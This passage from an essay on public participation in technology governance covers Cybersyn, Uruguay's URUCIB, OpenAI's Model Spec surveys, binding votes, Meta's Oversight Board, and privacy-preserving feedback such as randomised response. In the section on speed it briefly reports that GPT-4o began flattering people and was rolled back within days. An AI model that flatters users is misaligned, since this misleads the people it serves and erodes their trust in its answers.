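Beer judged the technology generously, given how late the alerts arrived and how little anyone used the simulator. His suspicion of the officials is hard to confirm. They may have ignored the meters to protect their positions, but the meters had been tried only once, with ten prototypes and a roomful of friends who rigged them, so a minister with no political motive might have ignored them too. Beer also admitted that the team had moved so quickly by going around the established bureaucracy. As a result, the officials who later received the system had never agreed to change how they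 worked.

### Other governments and the opposition

Some people wanted Cybersyn for purposes that Beer detested. Medina reports that Beer received invitations to build similar systems from Brazil, then a military dictatorship, and from South Africa under apartheid. A government that imprisons union leaders can also want daily figures on its mills' cotton supplies.

Chile's opposition was interested as well. In late July 1973, Beer received several messages from people on its side. By his account, they thought Cybersyn was the best project of Allende's presidency and expected Allende's successor to continue it, without any "nonsense" about worker participation. He did not name them, so we cannot tell how serious the offer was. But they evidently believed they could separate the software from the politics, which was the danger he had described in April.

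Allende heard about the approaches and sent a car to bring Beer to Santiago. Beer asked him how far he expected workers to control the economy, and Allende answered, "El máximo". On 8 September Allende ordered the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace, where it would have occupied one of the most important traditional rooms. The team finished the drawings in three days. Although Allende had insisted on participation, the move would have brought the information closer to him and further from any workers who might have wanted to see it. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the project ended with his government.

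### Uruguay's URUCIB

Beer got another chance in Uruguay. The country returned to democracy in March 1985 after twelve years of military rule, under a new president, Julio María Sanguinetti, whose office had no computers. Sanguinetti put Víctor Ganón, an engineer, in charge of finding out how computers could support the government's decisions. Ganón had admired Beer's work for years and wrote to ask for his help. Beer answered that he had been waiting twelve years for such a letter. Ganón tells the story in a chapter of Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021), a collection marking fifty years since Beer first went to Chile.

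They named the system URUCIB, for Uruguay and cybernetics. When they met Sanguinetti in July 1986, he took out a folder of mostly monetary statistics from the central bank and turned to a page near the end. It listed figures such as litres of milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, cattle slaughtered, cement used and fish caught. He said these were his favourites because he was a politician and wanted to know how people were feeling. Like absenteeism in Chile, such figures are only a rough guide to feelings.

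Beer wanted all the indices to come from flow charts of production, as in Chile. Ganón's team insisted on adding financial figures, data from other public bodies and the indicators Sanguinetti had asked for. Beer also urged them to include democratic and social indices from the start, so that people wouldn't see the project as technocratic. In late 1987 he asked to be called a consultant instead of a co-director and predicted that the work would take many years, but the system was ready in August 1988.

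| | Cybersyn | URUCIB |
|---|---|---|
| Main user | The state development corporation | The president |
| Source of the figures | Flow charts of factories | Flow charts, ministries, the central bank and other public bodies |
| Path of the figures | Telex, then punched cards, then a shared mainframe | From computer to computer over the telex network, then a dedicated PC |
| Time for a full cycle, according to Ganón | Sometimes more than two weeks | About a day |
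| Role of workers | Planned, but seldom practised | None that Ganón describes |

Sanguinetti received URUCIB on 3 October 1988 and used it for the rest of his term. His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, who came from the opposition, used it throughout his own term. The province of Buenos Aires and the presidencies of Nicaragua and Argentina also adopted the software, and Nicaragua was apparently still using it in 2005.

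URUCIB is the best evidence that Beer's filtering and display could work in a government office over several years. However, Ganón led the project, and his account gives no example of a decision that the system changed. URUCIB also succeeded in the form that Beer had feared in Chile, with the president as its client and citizens represented as buyers of milk and bus tickets. Everyone involved knew that the system served the president, so nobody had to give up any authority. This may be a large part of why URUCIB entered service when OGAS did not.

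### Medina's five lessons

Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, drew five lessons from Cybersyn for governments that regulate with large amounts of data and automated rules.

1. The state matters. Beer's team could connect factories because the government owned them and paid for the work. When that government fell, the project did too.
2. Older technologies have value. The telex machines were the part of Cybersyn that people used most, and Uruguay was still sending its data over a telex network in 1988.
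3. Privacy protection prevents abuse and preserves human freedom.
4. People need to be able to see how an algorithm works. Few Chilean workers knew that Cybersyn existed, so they could hardly object to what it measured.
5. Designers should think about machines and the people around them together, instead of expecting technology to fix a problem by itself. A colleague in the telex room could undo the protection that Cyberstride's time limits were supposed to give a manager.

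Medina concedes that parts of the argument are speculative, because nobody knows how Cybersyn would have worked in the long run. URUCIB did run for years, and it supports the second lesson more clearly than the others. It also complicates the first, because state support kept the system running without giving the public any influence over it.

### OpenAI asks the public

AI companies own the channels that carry users' feedback to them, and they normally decide what to do with it. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. The company then began asking outsiders what they thought of the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In a larger exercise in August 2025, the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views of its models' behaviour with what the Model Spec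 required.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the participants largely agreed with the Model Spec. A news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts agreement at 80 per cent and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries. Where participants disagreed with the spec, OpenAI adopted some changes, including to its rules on political content. It turned down or postponed others, such as letting the models write erotica for adults or political messages tailored to particular people.

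A thousand people would be enough to measure opinion in a population to within about 3 percentage points, if the company had picked them at random. But if they were spread evenly over 50 countries, there would be only 20 from each, and the margin of error for any one country would be about 22 points. The company can use a survey like this to find a rule that people nearly everywhere dislike, but not to show that people in Kenya want something different from people in Japan.

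OpenAI's report opens by stating that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but OpenAI's own staff decided which changes to accept. Their decisions may well have been wise, since political messages tailored to individual readers could be a powerful means of manipulation, and most survey participants may not have considered that. But the participants had no vote on the final text and nobody to appeal to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in ways to gather public feedback and presents them as a means of keeping humanity in control of AI. That description would be accurate only if the public had some power over the result.

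An outsider would also find it hard to judge the public's influence from the number of accepted changes. Suppose a survey produces 20 proposals: 15 would cost the company nothing and 5 would reduce its revenue. If the company adopts only the first 15, it can report that it accepted three-quarters of the proposals, even though it rejected every one that conflicted with its interests.

Other companies also keep the final decision. Anthropic's 2023 vote on principles was an experiment. Its own staff, after consulting outside experts, wrote the much longer constitution for its Claude models that it published in January 2026. Anthropic did set up a trust that can elect a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company. Such a body can bind a company, but users do not choose who sits on it.

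### When a vote has legal force

American voters can have more power over the buildings that house AI than over the models inside them. OpenAI could decline the advice of its survey participants. But many states let residents vote directly on some local laws, including rules about what may be built. If a town votes in a binding referendum to keep data centres out, a company normally can't build one there.

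Binding input gives people a reason to take part. A resident who spends an evening reading about water supplies knows that the vote may settle the matter, while someone who answers a company's survey can only hope that the answer persuades an employee. Binding input also matters most when the people in charge dislike what they hear. Beer's satisfaction meters did not legally oblige a minister to respond, so a minister could have ignored the readings.

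From 2009, Facebook promised to accept the outcome of user votes on its governing documents if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 it asked users to approve changes that would abolish these votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88 per cent of them opposed the changes. The threshold was about 300 million votes, so the result was not binding, and Facebook went ahead with the changes.

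A threshold that high made the promise almost worthless. But without one, fewer than one user in a thousand would have set the rules for everyone. Critics of binding votes fear this kind of capture, in which an activist group or a rival company mobilizes its supporters while most people don't notice the vote.

They also fear uninformed majorities. Few people can judge how much detail about a virus a chatbot can safely give a biology student. Even voters who understand a question may overlook people outside the electorate. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise and the demand for water, while customers elsewhere pay more for computing. That may be fair, since the town would otherwise put up with these problems for other people's benefit, but the customers have no vote.

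A panel chosen by lot would reduce both dangers. Its members could hear evidence for several days, and a campaign could not pack the panel with supporters as it could an open vote. The organisers would still choose the experts and write the questions, which was Beer's objection to opinion polls. If the company pays the organisers, the panel could become another channel the company controls.

The third objection is speed. When GPT-4o began flattering people, OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. A rule requiring a month's notice and a public vote would have prolonged the harm. Chile's time limits suggest a way around this. A company could act at once in an emergency, but the measure would lapse after, say, 60 days unless an independent panel approved it. The company would therefore have to explain itself while people still remembered the facts.

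The Oversight Board created by Meta, Facebook's parent company, can order it to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has agreed to obey unless doing so would break the law. Meta can reject the board's advice on general policy but has to respond publicly within 60 days. An AI developer could accept the same two duties, for example by letting an outside panel reverse an unfair account ban and by giving reasons whenever it rejects a survey's advice on its models' behaviour. Even when the developer is free to refuse, having to respond makes its refusals visible. However, Meta chose which decisions its board could review, and only a law could impose such duties on an unwilling company.

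### What feedback reveals about the sender

The more a vote counts, the more the organisers need to know about the voters, if only to stop someone from voting twice. Public elections check names at the polling place and keep them off the ballots. Chatbot feedback usually has no such separation. A thumbs-down is linked to an account and a conversation, which may be about an illness, a divorce or a plan to join a strike.

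Beer's meters protected anonymity better because they showed only a total and kept no record of who had contributed what. But in a small group, a total can still reveal an individual's setting. Suppose ten workers' meters average 50 per cent, and the average rises to 55.6 when one worker goes home. The settings add up to 500 both before and after, so the worker who left must have been at zero. A manager who watched the display and saw who left could have worked out who was unhappy.

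Governments may also use feedback for purposes that nobody mentioned when people gave it. Allende's officials could see from absenteeism figures where workers were discontented, and the generals could have used the same figures to predict strikes. The generals stopped the project instead, but workers in 1972 could not have known who would be reading their figures by the end of 1973. Similarly, a promise from a chatbot company's current management gives users only weak protection, because the company may change owners or a court may demand the records. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers suing it over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. OpenAI objected but had to comply for several months.

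A developer can avoid part of the problem by never collecting each person's honest answer. In randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin before answering a sensitive question. They tell the truth if it lands heads, but if it lands tails they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails.

Suppose 10,000 users answer in this way whether a chatbot has ever pressed political opinions on them, and it has done so to 2,000. About 5,000 people tell the truth, and 1,000 of those say yes. The other 5,000 answer at random, and about 2,500 of them say yes. The developer receives 3,500 yeses, subtracts the 2,500 expected by chance, and doubles the remaining 1,000 to get the correct total of 2,000. Anyone who later obtains the records can't tell whether a particular person was telling the truth, and fewer than half of those who said yes had the experience. The estimate is less precise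 than one from direct answers, and in this example the developer needs nearly six times as many people to make it equally reliable.

Randomised response works for counting complaints, but somebody has to read the conversation to find out what went wrong. An independent panel that hears appeals would need the record too, just as an inspector would have needed the daily readings that Beer wanted to delete. With the user's permission, a developer could read each conversation that the user complains about, remove the name, and delete the text once the period for appeals has passed. It could also keep complaints apart from the data it uses for advertising or hands to the police on request. A court or a new government could still demand whatever hasn't been deleted, so how long a developer keeps a complaint matters at least as much as its promises about who may read it.
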